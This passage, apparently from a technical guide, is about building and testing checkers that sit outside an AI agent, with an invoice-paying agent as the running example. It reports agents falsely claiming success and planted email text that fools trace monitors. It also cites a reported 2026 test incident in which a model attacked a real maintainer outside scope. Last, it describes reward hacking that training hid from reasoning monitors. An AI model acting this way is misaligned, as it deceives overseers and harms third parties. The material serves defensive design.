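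To ensure that the check runs every time, the company must find every other route to the bank. These may include a payment card saved in a browser, a web login for the bank in a shared password file, or an old script that pays salaries from the same account. By Anderson's reasoning, the company must either send the salary script's payments through the service or protect and verify the script as carefully as the service. The agent could also email a clerk and ask them to make a payment by hand. Restricting the agent to fixed email templates would prevent most such requests, and the clerk should in any case pay only from the approvals table.

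The company can look for forgotten routes by switching off the payment service for an hour and having someone try to pay a small test invoice with the agent's permissions. Every attempt should fail.

The service stays small if the agent does the difficult reading. The agent opens the PDF, works out which supplier sent it and matches it to an approval. The service only compares a handful of fields, so it may need only a few hundred lines of code, which two people can read in an afternoon. If the agent misreads an invoice, the service still checks the resulting request against the company's records, as it does every request.

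Anderson doubted that adding controls later could make an insecure system secure. The payment service partly avoids this problem because it removes the agent's ability to make payments instead of leaving that ability in place and adding a control.

### The trusted base

The trusted base consists of the components that must work correctly for the checker's verdict to mean anything. It is always larger than the checker. Anderson's concept assumes, for instance, that the system has correctly identified every user, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. For the invoice agent, the trusted base includes:

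- the payment service, its rules and the software libraries it uses
- the approvals table and the login system that establishes who made each entry
- the supplier register, including the dates of changes
- the payment log, the clock and the database that reserves money against the cap
- the operating system and network settings that keep the agent off the service's machine
- the bank's interface
- the people who can change any of these

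The language model, its instructions, the invoices and incoming email are not on the list, and the design should keep them off it. The service should take the invoice number, supplier and amount from the manager's approval, not from the agent's request. If it took the number from the request, and the agent typed 8812 the first time and 08812 the second, one bill could look like two and get past the rule against double payment.

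Writing down the list often reveals components nobody had considered part of the checker. For example, if the approvals system emails password reset links to a mailbox the agent can open, the agent can reset the manager's password and act as the manager. Either that mailbox belongs in the trusted base or, better, the agent loses access to it.

Small translation programs, such as the one Kekatos and colleagues used to classify tools by name, are also easy to overlook. They labelled 54 names by hand, and the program agreed exactly on 47. When they tried four versions of the classification on the AgentDojo recordings, without changing the logic of the rules, the detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. A machine-checked proof of the monitor would not have corrected a misclassified tool, because the proof takes the events the monitor receives as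 given.

The list is also useful after launch. When a library, a login system or the bank's interface changes, the company knows that part of the checker has changed and needs retesting. A change to the agent's model or instructions does not affect the guarantee in the same way, though it may affect how many requests the service has to refuse.

### Agents that report success

Even a checker that nobody can tamper with will reach wrong verdicts if it relies on the agent's account of what happened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani measured how often agents report success when the records contradict them. The main data are 9,876 recorded runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent's last message claimed an action, such as a refund, that it had not completed. In another 753, the agent said that it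 could not finish, and the remaining 361 were unclear. Software sorted the messages by their wording, and human reviewers agreed with its labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The false reports made up 6.2% of all runs, but 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks. By model, they ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

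On telecom tasks, only 3% of failures came with a false report. In these tasks the simulated customer can also check and change things, so a second party can notice that nothing happened. This may explain the low rate, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and had just 15 cases.

Agents in AppWorld write "success" or "fail" into a database, so their claims can be measured without interpreting the wording of messages. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% had "success". The figure covers only two agent designs and older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents report success on failed runs.

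Better tools and instructions can make an agent's reports more accurate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response declared the failure. Adding one sentence to the instructions that gave the agent a name for the failed state reduced dishonest answers about tenfold. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses with ordinary instructions, 9.3% when told to be open about failures, and 0.8% when required to follow a structured format for evidence.

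These changes are cheap and worth making. The bank tool should return "payment rejected" instead of an empty reply, for example. But the checker still cannot tell which of the agent's reports are the false ones, so it should get each fact from a source the agent cannot write to:

| Fact the rule needs | Unreliable source | Source for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approved the invoice | The agent's statement, or an email that mentions an approval | The approvals table |
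| The account belongs to the supplier | The number on the invoice | The supplier register |
| The account details are older than three days | The agent's memory of its last lookup | The register's history of changes |
| The day's payments are under the cap | A running total kept by the agent | The total that the payment service keeps |
| The supplier received the money | The agent's message "payment sent" | The bank's record, and the supplier if there is any doubt |

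The agent can still help by pointing the service to the right record, for example by sending an approval number, but the service opens the record itself. If the number is wrong, the service either refuses the request or correctly reads a different approval. The verdict does not depend on the agent's description of the approval.

### Planted text in the trace

False evidence can also come from outside the agent. A trace contains emails, web pages and documents, and the people who wrote them may know how the checker reads them. The payee rule described earlier allows a transfer only if the account has already appeared in account data, so it matters whether the checker correctly identifies where the data came from.

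Kekatos and colleagues tested this by taking recordings that their rules had flagged and adding one line of text that named the attacker's account or address. Some wordings had no effect. The effective ones made the checker accept the attacker as a known contact in 94.0% of 403 flagged banking runs and 99.0% of 203 flagged office runs. The experiment did not run any agents, so the text only had to change the checker's verdict, not a model's behavior.

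Trusting only data returned by tools does not fix the problem. An agent reads its email through a tool, so an attacker's email also counts as tool data. The office rule already had this restriction, and it failed on 99% of the runs.

The repair that worked was to have the checker record every lookup the agent makes and treat an account as known only if it appears in the result of one of those lookups. An email containing what looks like an account record does not answer any open lookup, so the checker ignores it. With this change, none of the planted lines reversed a verdict, and the rules caught as many attacks and flagged as many harmless runs as before. An attacker who can forge a matching lookup, or who controls the system that answers it, could still get through.

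Without an attack, the weak rule and the repaired rule give the same verdicts. A company that tested both on last month's logs would see no reason to prefer either, and might choose the weak rule because it is simpler.

The invoice agent's payment service avoids this attack by looking up the account in the supplier register when the request arrives, rather than searching the agent's trace for it. An attacker would have to get a false entry into the register, where the three-day wait applies.

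### Asking the agent whether an action is harmful

A check that takes less work is to ask the agent, before it acts, whether the action is allowed. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests that the agent can answer correctly without the answer changing what it does.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating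 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in a simulation. They stopped the run just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From each edited summary, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test, and separately let it continue the task.

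After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. After a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added as well, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. The experiments used difficult hacking tasks, and nobody has shown that a model would behave the same way when paying invoices.

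They are still a good reason not to count the agent's own answer as a check. If the invoice agent answers "no, this payment has no approval", that does not stop the payment, so the service has to refuse it. The 3 runs out of 25 also suggest that a prohibition in the agent's context is useful for guiding the agent but too weak for payments that nobody can reverse.

A checker that reads the model's reasoning can also miss an attack. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified an attack with a bad inference. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a monitor Anthropic used in an earlier incident would probably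 have missed similar behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Evidence that the model did not write, such as the address of the server it contacted, does not have this problem.

### Training on a check

An agent can also learn to satisfy a check without doing what the check is meant to measure. When this happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking. A coding agent might change the tests that grade its program, or write a program that gives correct answers only for the tested cases. Running the tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit prevents it from changing them, and tests it has never seen can reveal a program that handles only the known cases.

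Training can make reward hacking harder to see. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a training run in which the grading could also see the model's written reasoning:

| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
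| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for such words would have seen a large improvement while the solutions got worse. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the drop. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

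The same thing could happen on a small scale at the invoice agent's company. Suppose the company flags any payment where the agent's explanation expresses doubt, and a developer keeps adjusting the agent's instructions until the flags stop. The company can no longer tell from the flags whether the agent has become more careful or has just stopped writing "I am not sure about this account".

Training an agent to pass the approval check carries less risk if the agent cannot write to the approvals table, because it can then pass only by requesting payments that a manager has approved. So the company can safely use a check as a training signal when the evidence comes from outside the agent, but should be wary when the agent writes the evidence. It is also sensible to keep at least one measurement out of training and prompt adjustment, such as a monthly sample of payments that an accountant traces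 back to the original paperwork.

### What separation costs

The main argument against this separation is that the checker loses context. The agent has read the whole correspondence with the paper supplier, which shows that invoice 8840 replaces 8812 because 8812 had the wrong delivery address. The payment service has only two approvals for the same amount to the same supplier. It will either pay both or, under a stricter rule against similar payments, refuse one that may be legitimate. A checker inside the agent could use everything the agent has read.

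This drawback is real, since the payee rule had a lower false alarm rate because it used the history in the trace. But in the experiment with planted text, that same history fooled the rule. Whether a piece of context is safe for the checker to use depends on who can write it.

In one of Advani's experiments, AI judges read 295 of the recorded runs and had to tell false reports of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 with the full transcript. It scored 0.640 without the agent's closing message, and 0.632 with the official task description added. Removing the agent's own claim helped about as much as adding reliable information, and four of the five judges did better without it. The differences are small for a sample of this size, and all the scores are poor, but they don't support the idea that a checker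 needs the agent's account of what happened.

The company can safely give the payment service several kinds of context. The service can read the approvals, the register and the payment log directly. It can also use the original request from the person who assigned the work, if that request comes from the company's own system and not from the agent's summary. The record of tool calls is safe too, if the software that runs the tools writes it. Kekatos and colleagues point out that this software already has all twelve of their proposed fields at the moment of the call.

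If the missing fact exists only in an email, somebody can copy it into a protected record. In the replaced-invoice example, the manager marks 8812 as cancelled in the approvals table, and the service then rejects it without interpreting the email. This takes the manager a few seconds, but the extra work could be a serious burden for a company that pays hundreds of corrected invoices a month. Such a company might do better to ask suppliers to put the old invoice's number in a fixed field.

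A person reviewing a held payment can see the agent's explanations, labelled as the agent's claims and placed beside the records. The service can also use them, but only as a reason to be stricter. If the agent writes that the supplier "seems to have moved to a new bank", the service can hold the payment and alert the manager. If the agent writes that the new bank is nothing to worry about, the payment still stays on hold until someone has phoned the supplier.

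## Using a second AI model as the checker

Some properties concern the meaning of text, and fixed rules cannot test them. Suppose the company lets the agent answer suppliers' questions in its own words, because no template covers a dispute about damaged paper. The company also requires that no email commit it to anything a manager has not approved. A supplier then writes that prices will rise by 6% in March, and the agent drafts the reply "Thanks, that works for us." The reply probably accepts the increase. A search for words such as "agree" or "promise" would miss it, and one broad enough to catch it would also stop the agent from confirming a delivery time.

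A second language model can read both emails and judge what the reply commits the company to. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this kind of work, using a benchmark of 2,458 cases, each with an agent's output, one written requirement and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the records of coding agents. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, about the same as the best model.

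Judge models still miss subtle violations. In an example adapted from the benchmark, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a rule against exposing secrets. The judge model passed this reply because the key stayed secret. Human reviewers marked it as a violation because the assistant had disclosed the rule.

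### The false-acceptance formula

The share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the checker is

Pr(false acceptance) = Pr(agent wrong) × Pr(checker accepts, given that error).

Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 emails and 100 of them break the rule. A checker that accepts 10% of those 100 lets 10 through, or 1% of all emails, while one that accepts 60% lets 60 through, or 6% of all emails.

How often a checker accepts wrong answers depends on the kind of error. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged three kinds of wrong answer to the same 1,929 questions. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of answers to a different question. Testing the company's email checker on absurd drafts would therefore probably understate how often it accepts the agent's real mistakes, which are likely to be plausible.

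Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report figures for both factors in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. One model answered a question, and a second could challenge the answer before accepting or rejecting it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The table shows how many wrong first answers the checker accepted unchanged.

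| Answering model and checker | Questions | First answer wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong and accepted, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 22.7% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 23.7% | 14.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 58.1% | 36.9% | 21.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 81.3% | 32.1% | 26.1% |

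Harder questions raised both factors. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of wrong answers but only 25.0% of right ones, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. Newer models get more of these questions right, which lowers the first factor but not necessarily the second. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect.

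Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers deliberately. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told to be especially convincing. Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's sincere mistakes. The comparison is rough because there were only 47 sincere mistakes, all from questions that Sonnet found hard. Still, the result fits the advice in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* to measure a checker on the agent's own errors rather than on invented ones.

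### Programs that failed together

Long before language models, engineers tried to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the programs. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

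In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

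Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them, even though the California program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall.

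The common faults came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Neither fault came from the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

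They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they noted that other programs might give different results. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce.

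### What different models have in common

A checker from another company may have learned from much of the same text as the agent's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

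Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but in the first dataset accuracy was a stronger predictor of this agreement. Sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with an increase of more than 5 points. A more accurate checker may therefore share more of the agent's remaining errors.

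Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, and each judge marked an answer correct if it matched its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake. Some judges also significantly overrated models from their own company, which suggests that a model's tendency to favour its own work (self-preference) can extend to related models.

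Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied models that check written solutions. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and science questions. In the main comparison, 21 models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family and solutions from models in other families. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct.

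In the email example, 90% of drafts are acceptable before any check. Out of 1,000 drafts, a checker that passes all the acceptable ones and 10% of the bad ones accepts 910, of which 900 (98.9%) are acceptable, a gain of 8.9 percentage points. If it passes 60% of the bad ones, the gain is only 3.8 points.

Gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. It also fell as the two models' solutions became more similar. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. The gain from self-checking may be smaller partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, which leaves fewer errors for the same model to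 find in a second check. The study covers open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for the largest current models.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

The easiest way to separate a checker from the agent is to start a new conversation with the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared this with using a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Over 900 sessions, reviewers looked for these 150 errors. The table reports F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error.

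| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh conversation with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model | 24.0% |

Only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh conversation. Results also varied by kind of work, which the averages don't show. On code, Claude in a fresh conversation scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, while on tutorials Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%.

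The advantage of using a different model was clearer when Song combined reviews. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

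The mixed pair missed 65 errors. It would have missed about 54 if the two reviewers had the same individual success rates but their misses were independent. Both figures depend on software that matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords. The software may have undercounted Claude's findings because many of its fresh reviews were in English. Because the errors were planted, the study does not measure how readily a reviewer accepts the mistakes Claude makes in ordinary work.

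### Checkers with different errors

Peng and colleagues offer the best evidence that a second checker helps. They compared the cases that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, Claude was strict, while the other two tended to accept partial answers.

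This does not necessarily conflict with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Neither study measured the second factor in the formula.

Agreement on wrong answers is measured only on the questions that both models get wrong. Suppose the agent and the checker each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, but they have only five of those questions in common and give the same wrong answer to three of the five. Their agreement is 60%, but a checker that accepts only answers matching its own would accept just three of the agent's 50 errors, or 6%.

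Overlap is the share of two checkers' combined mistakes that both make. Suppose the agent writes 100 bad emails and each checker accepts 60 of them, including 20 that both accept. If they make no other mistakes, the overlap is 20%, because they share 20 of the 100 mistakes. Requiring approval from both would let through 20 bad emails, while either checker alone would let through 60. A low overlap is a good reason to combine two checkers, but it does not show that either is good on its own.

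Checkers' errors can also be correlated when their overlap is low. If two checkers each misjudge 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of cases and at least one errs on 19%, so the overlap is about 5%. The error rates in Peng and colleagues' study were roughly this size, so an overlap of 16.1% or 20.6% is three or four times what independence would produce.

A checker may also accept many of the agent's errors because it is lenient with every model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to separate leniency from a shared blind spot. The checker is shown only wrong answers, without being told which model wrote them. The test is whether it accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each model's mistakes are.

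Stricter instructions may fix a lenient checker, but a blind spot calls for a different model or better evidence. Stricter instructions also need testing, because on coding records they raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### Setting up the email checker

The company should choose a checker from a different model family than the agent's, provided that it is good at the task. Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, scored 51.6% on research reports in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, barely better than guessing. Even a strong model from another family raises some false alarms. Song attributed 9.4% of the false alarms from other models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. An email checker might similarly flag a new tax form as nonexistent.

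The checker should see the supplier's email, the draft reply and the rule, but not the agent's argument for sending the draft. An argument can sway a checker even if it has no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Advani's judges also mostly did better without the agent's closing message. There is less reason to hide the original request. When Song hid it, F1 changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points, depending on the model, and Song did not test whether these changes were more than chance.

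A different model can still make the same mistake if it reads the same misleading email, so the checker also needs evidence from another source. In 72% of the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. The model that judged the runs estimated that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of all failures.

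For the emails, this evidence is a table of what managers have agreed with each supplier. The checker can then list every commitment in a draft, such as "accepts a 6% price rise from March", and name the table entry that allows each one, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the draft is acceptable. An ordinary program confirms that each entry exists and belongs to the right supplier. If the checker names no entry for a commitment, the email waits for a manager. The checker can still overlook a commitment or misread an entry, but the program prevents it from citing an agreement that isn't in the table.

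Asking the checker about one rule at a time also helps. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding record into a single request, every model they tested did worse, often by more than ten points.

Asking the same checker several times helps only with errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of bad emails on average. If each bad email has a 10% chance of acceptance at every check, only 0.1% will pass three checks. But if 10% of bad emails are of a kind the checker always accepts, and it always rejects the rest, 10% will pass however often it checks. In Peng and colleagues' tests, three to five votes by the same model gave most of the benefit of voting.

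Adding different models helps more, but each one adds less than an independent check would. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Checkers with similar tendencies add especially little. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect false citations, found that checkers with similar false alarm rates tended to make similar errors. The company might therefore do better to pair a strict checker with a lenient one than to use two strict ones.

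None of these studies used supplier emails, so the company has to measure joint errors on its own drafts. Two people who know the contracts could label real drafts until they have found 100 that break the rule, without seeing any model's verdict. Each candidate checker then judges those 100. The results might look like this:

| | Second checker accepts | Second checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First checker accepts | 8 | 12 |
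| First checker rejects | 7 | 73 |

The first checker accepts 20 of the 100 bad drafts and the second accepts 15. If their errors were independent, about three bad drafts would get past both, but eight do. If 10% of all drafts break the rule, the first checker alone would let through 20 bad emails for every 1,000 drafts, and requiring both approvals would reduce this to eight.

The second checker also delays good emails. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 900 acceptable drafts, it stops up to 45 that the first checker would have sent, while catching 12 more bad ones. That may be worthwhile for emails about prices and contracts, where one careless sentence could cost thousands of dollars. For questions about delivery times, the first checker is probably enough.

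## Testing whether the checker works

The invoice agent's company now has a payment service that enforces fixed rules and two models that read emails. It still has to test whether they work, starting with whether they are switched on.

### Whether the check is running

GitHub lets companies control its coding assistant, Copilot, through a central file of managed settings. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that prevents Copilot from skipping the prompts that ask a developer to approve an action. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for this file. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a blog post by Convective, a firm that sells AI services, quotes GitHub's reason that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An administrator who mistypes one character in a sensible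 rule can therefore end up with no rule in force, possibly without any warning.

The invoice agent's company could make the same mistake. If someone types "daily_cpa" instead of "daily_cap" in the rules file, and the payment service ignores unknown settings, the service starts with no cap. Payments go through and the log shows no violations. The service should not start if the file contains an unknown setting or lacks a required one.

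A valid file may also reach the program late. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it every hour. Someone who tightens a rule and tests it in an open session may therefore be testing the old rule. Convective recommends starting a new session after every change and checking which rules the agent loaded. The payment service records the rule version with each payment, so the administrators can check it on the first payment after a change.

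Repairing a fault does not always undo its effects. An error in GitHub's Copilot settings sometimes let organisations within an enterprise enable features whose policy the enterprise had not configured. GitHub fixed the error but, to avoid disrupting work, left these features on wherever organisations had already enabled them (GitHub, 2025). An administrator who read only about the fix might not have checked for features that were still on.

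Rules can also work in one client but be missing from another. GitHub (2026) calls any client outside a company's policy a gap. It extended its managed settings to the Copilot app and the cloud version of the agent on 27 July, almost four weeks after making them generally available for other clients.

The most convincing test is to attempt something forbidden. Every morning, a script could try to send one cent through the payment service to another of the company's own accounts, for an invoice nobody has approved. The service should refuse and give the missing approval as its reason. The reason matters because a crashed service would also fail to make the payment. The receiving account has to be in the supplier register, because otherwise the service may reject the account without checking for approval.

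The script then requests one cent for an approved test invoice, and this payment should go through. Without this step, a service that refuses every payment would pass the test. The manager can approve a month's worth of test invoices in advance, each with its own number.

### Known violations and known good runs

The morning test covers one rule. A fuller set of tests needs at least one violation of every rule, paired with a compliant case that differs as little as possible. For the three-day wait, the pair could be a payment 71 hours after a change of bank details and another after 73 hours. For the cap, one payment could bring the day's total to exactly $50,000 and the other could take it one cent over. Obvious violations are less useful because a service that counts calendar days instead of hours, for example, would still stop a payment made five minutes after the change.

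In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used pairs like these to test the program that graded their experiment. For each of 91 cases, they scripted one run that handled the case correctly and one that made the typical mistake. The grading program had to pass the first run, detect the mistake in the second and assign it the right severity.

They also tested a language model as a checker of the agents' actions. On development cases, it stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks but allowed only 16 or 17 of 20 correct runs, depending on the attempt. Twenty runs is a small sample, but it was enough to predict the many false alarms the model later raised.

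A checker that misses some violations can still get a perfect score on a small test. If it misses a share m of violations, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A checker that misses 10% would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a checker catches all n violations in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is at most 10% therefore takes about 30 tests without a miss, and showing that it is at most 1% takes about 300.

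Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its tests, which by this rule would put its miss rate below 0.9% for similar attacks. But the rule assumes independent cases, and Sistla and colleagues took 199 of the 344 from a benchmark with only four attack goals. The tests therefore provide strong evidence that Tether blocks attacks with those four goals, but little evidence about attacks with other goals.

Repeating the same test of a fixed rule thirty times adds almost nothing, since the program gives the same answer every time. The company learns more by testing different suppliers, currencies and times of day, and invoices with accents in the supplier's name. A model that judges emails can give different answers to the same email, so the company should both vary the cases and repeat them.

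### Breaking the system on purpose

The mutation tests described earlier for single rules also work on a whole system. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires these tests for every release of an agent platform. Each invariant comes with deliberately broken versions of the system, and the release fails if the checking program does not catch them.

The checking program works on a simplified model of the platform. In the real platform, a control component examines each action the agent proposes and issues a single-use token for each one it approves. The tools reject any action without a token. The simplified model leaves out the language model and keeps only the tokens, the verdicts, the tools and a supervisor that can stop an agent. It has 291 reachable states, few enough for the program to visit them all. The program found no state in which an action had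 gone ahead without a valid token, a stopped agent had acted again, or a token had worked twice.

Soni then broke the model in three ways. The program found a four-step sequence in which an action bypassed the control component, a five-step sequence in which a token was reused, and an eight-step sequence in which a stopped agent kept acting. It explores all one-step sequences, then all two-step sequences, and so on, so the first violation it finds is also the shortest, which makes the fault easier to understand.

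Later releases added two more models, each with 273 reachable states. One covers the platform's memory. It has four broken versions, including one that deletes a fact but keeps records derived from it. The other, which has five broken versions, covers an agent that uses tools within a budget. The program caught all nine broken versions.

The invoice agent's company could build a similar model for a single invoice. The state records whether the manager's approval is in force, how many payments the service has made, and whether any of them lacked an approval. The manager can approve or withdraw, and the agent can request payment. The service pays only if there is an approval and no earlier payment. This model has just four reachable states (approved or not, paid or not), and all four are acceptable. Three broken versions would show whether the program can find trouble:

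| Fault | Shortest violation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The service does not test for an approval | pay | 1 |
| The service does not test for an earlier payment | approve, pay, pay again | 3 |
| Testing and paying are separate steps | approve, pass the test, withdraw the approval, pay | 4 |

The last fault also allows a double payment in five steps, if two copies of the agent both pass the test after the approval and then both pay. Checking every state of a model with only one copy would not reveal this, because a single copy always finishes a payment before it tests the next one.

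Soni acknowledges that the results cover only small models of the platform's coordination and exclude the learned component that scores how risky an action is. To keep the models close to the code, the test suite replays execution traces through them. One million artificial but legal traces passed, and a handmade trace that bypassed the control component failed, as it should. Still, the six invariants of the platform's core have only three broken versions to test them, and the person who built the platform wrote all the tests. Soni plans a public challenge in which outsiders attack the system, but had no results to report.

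### Proving that the rules imply the invariant

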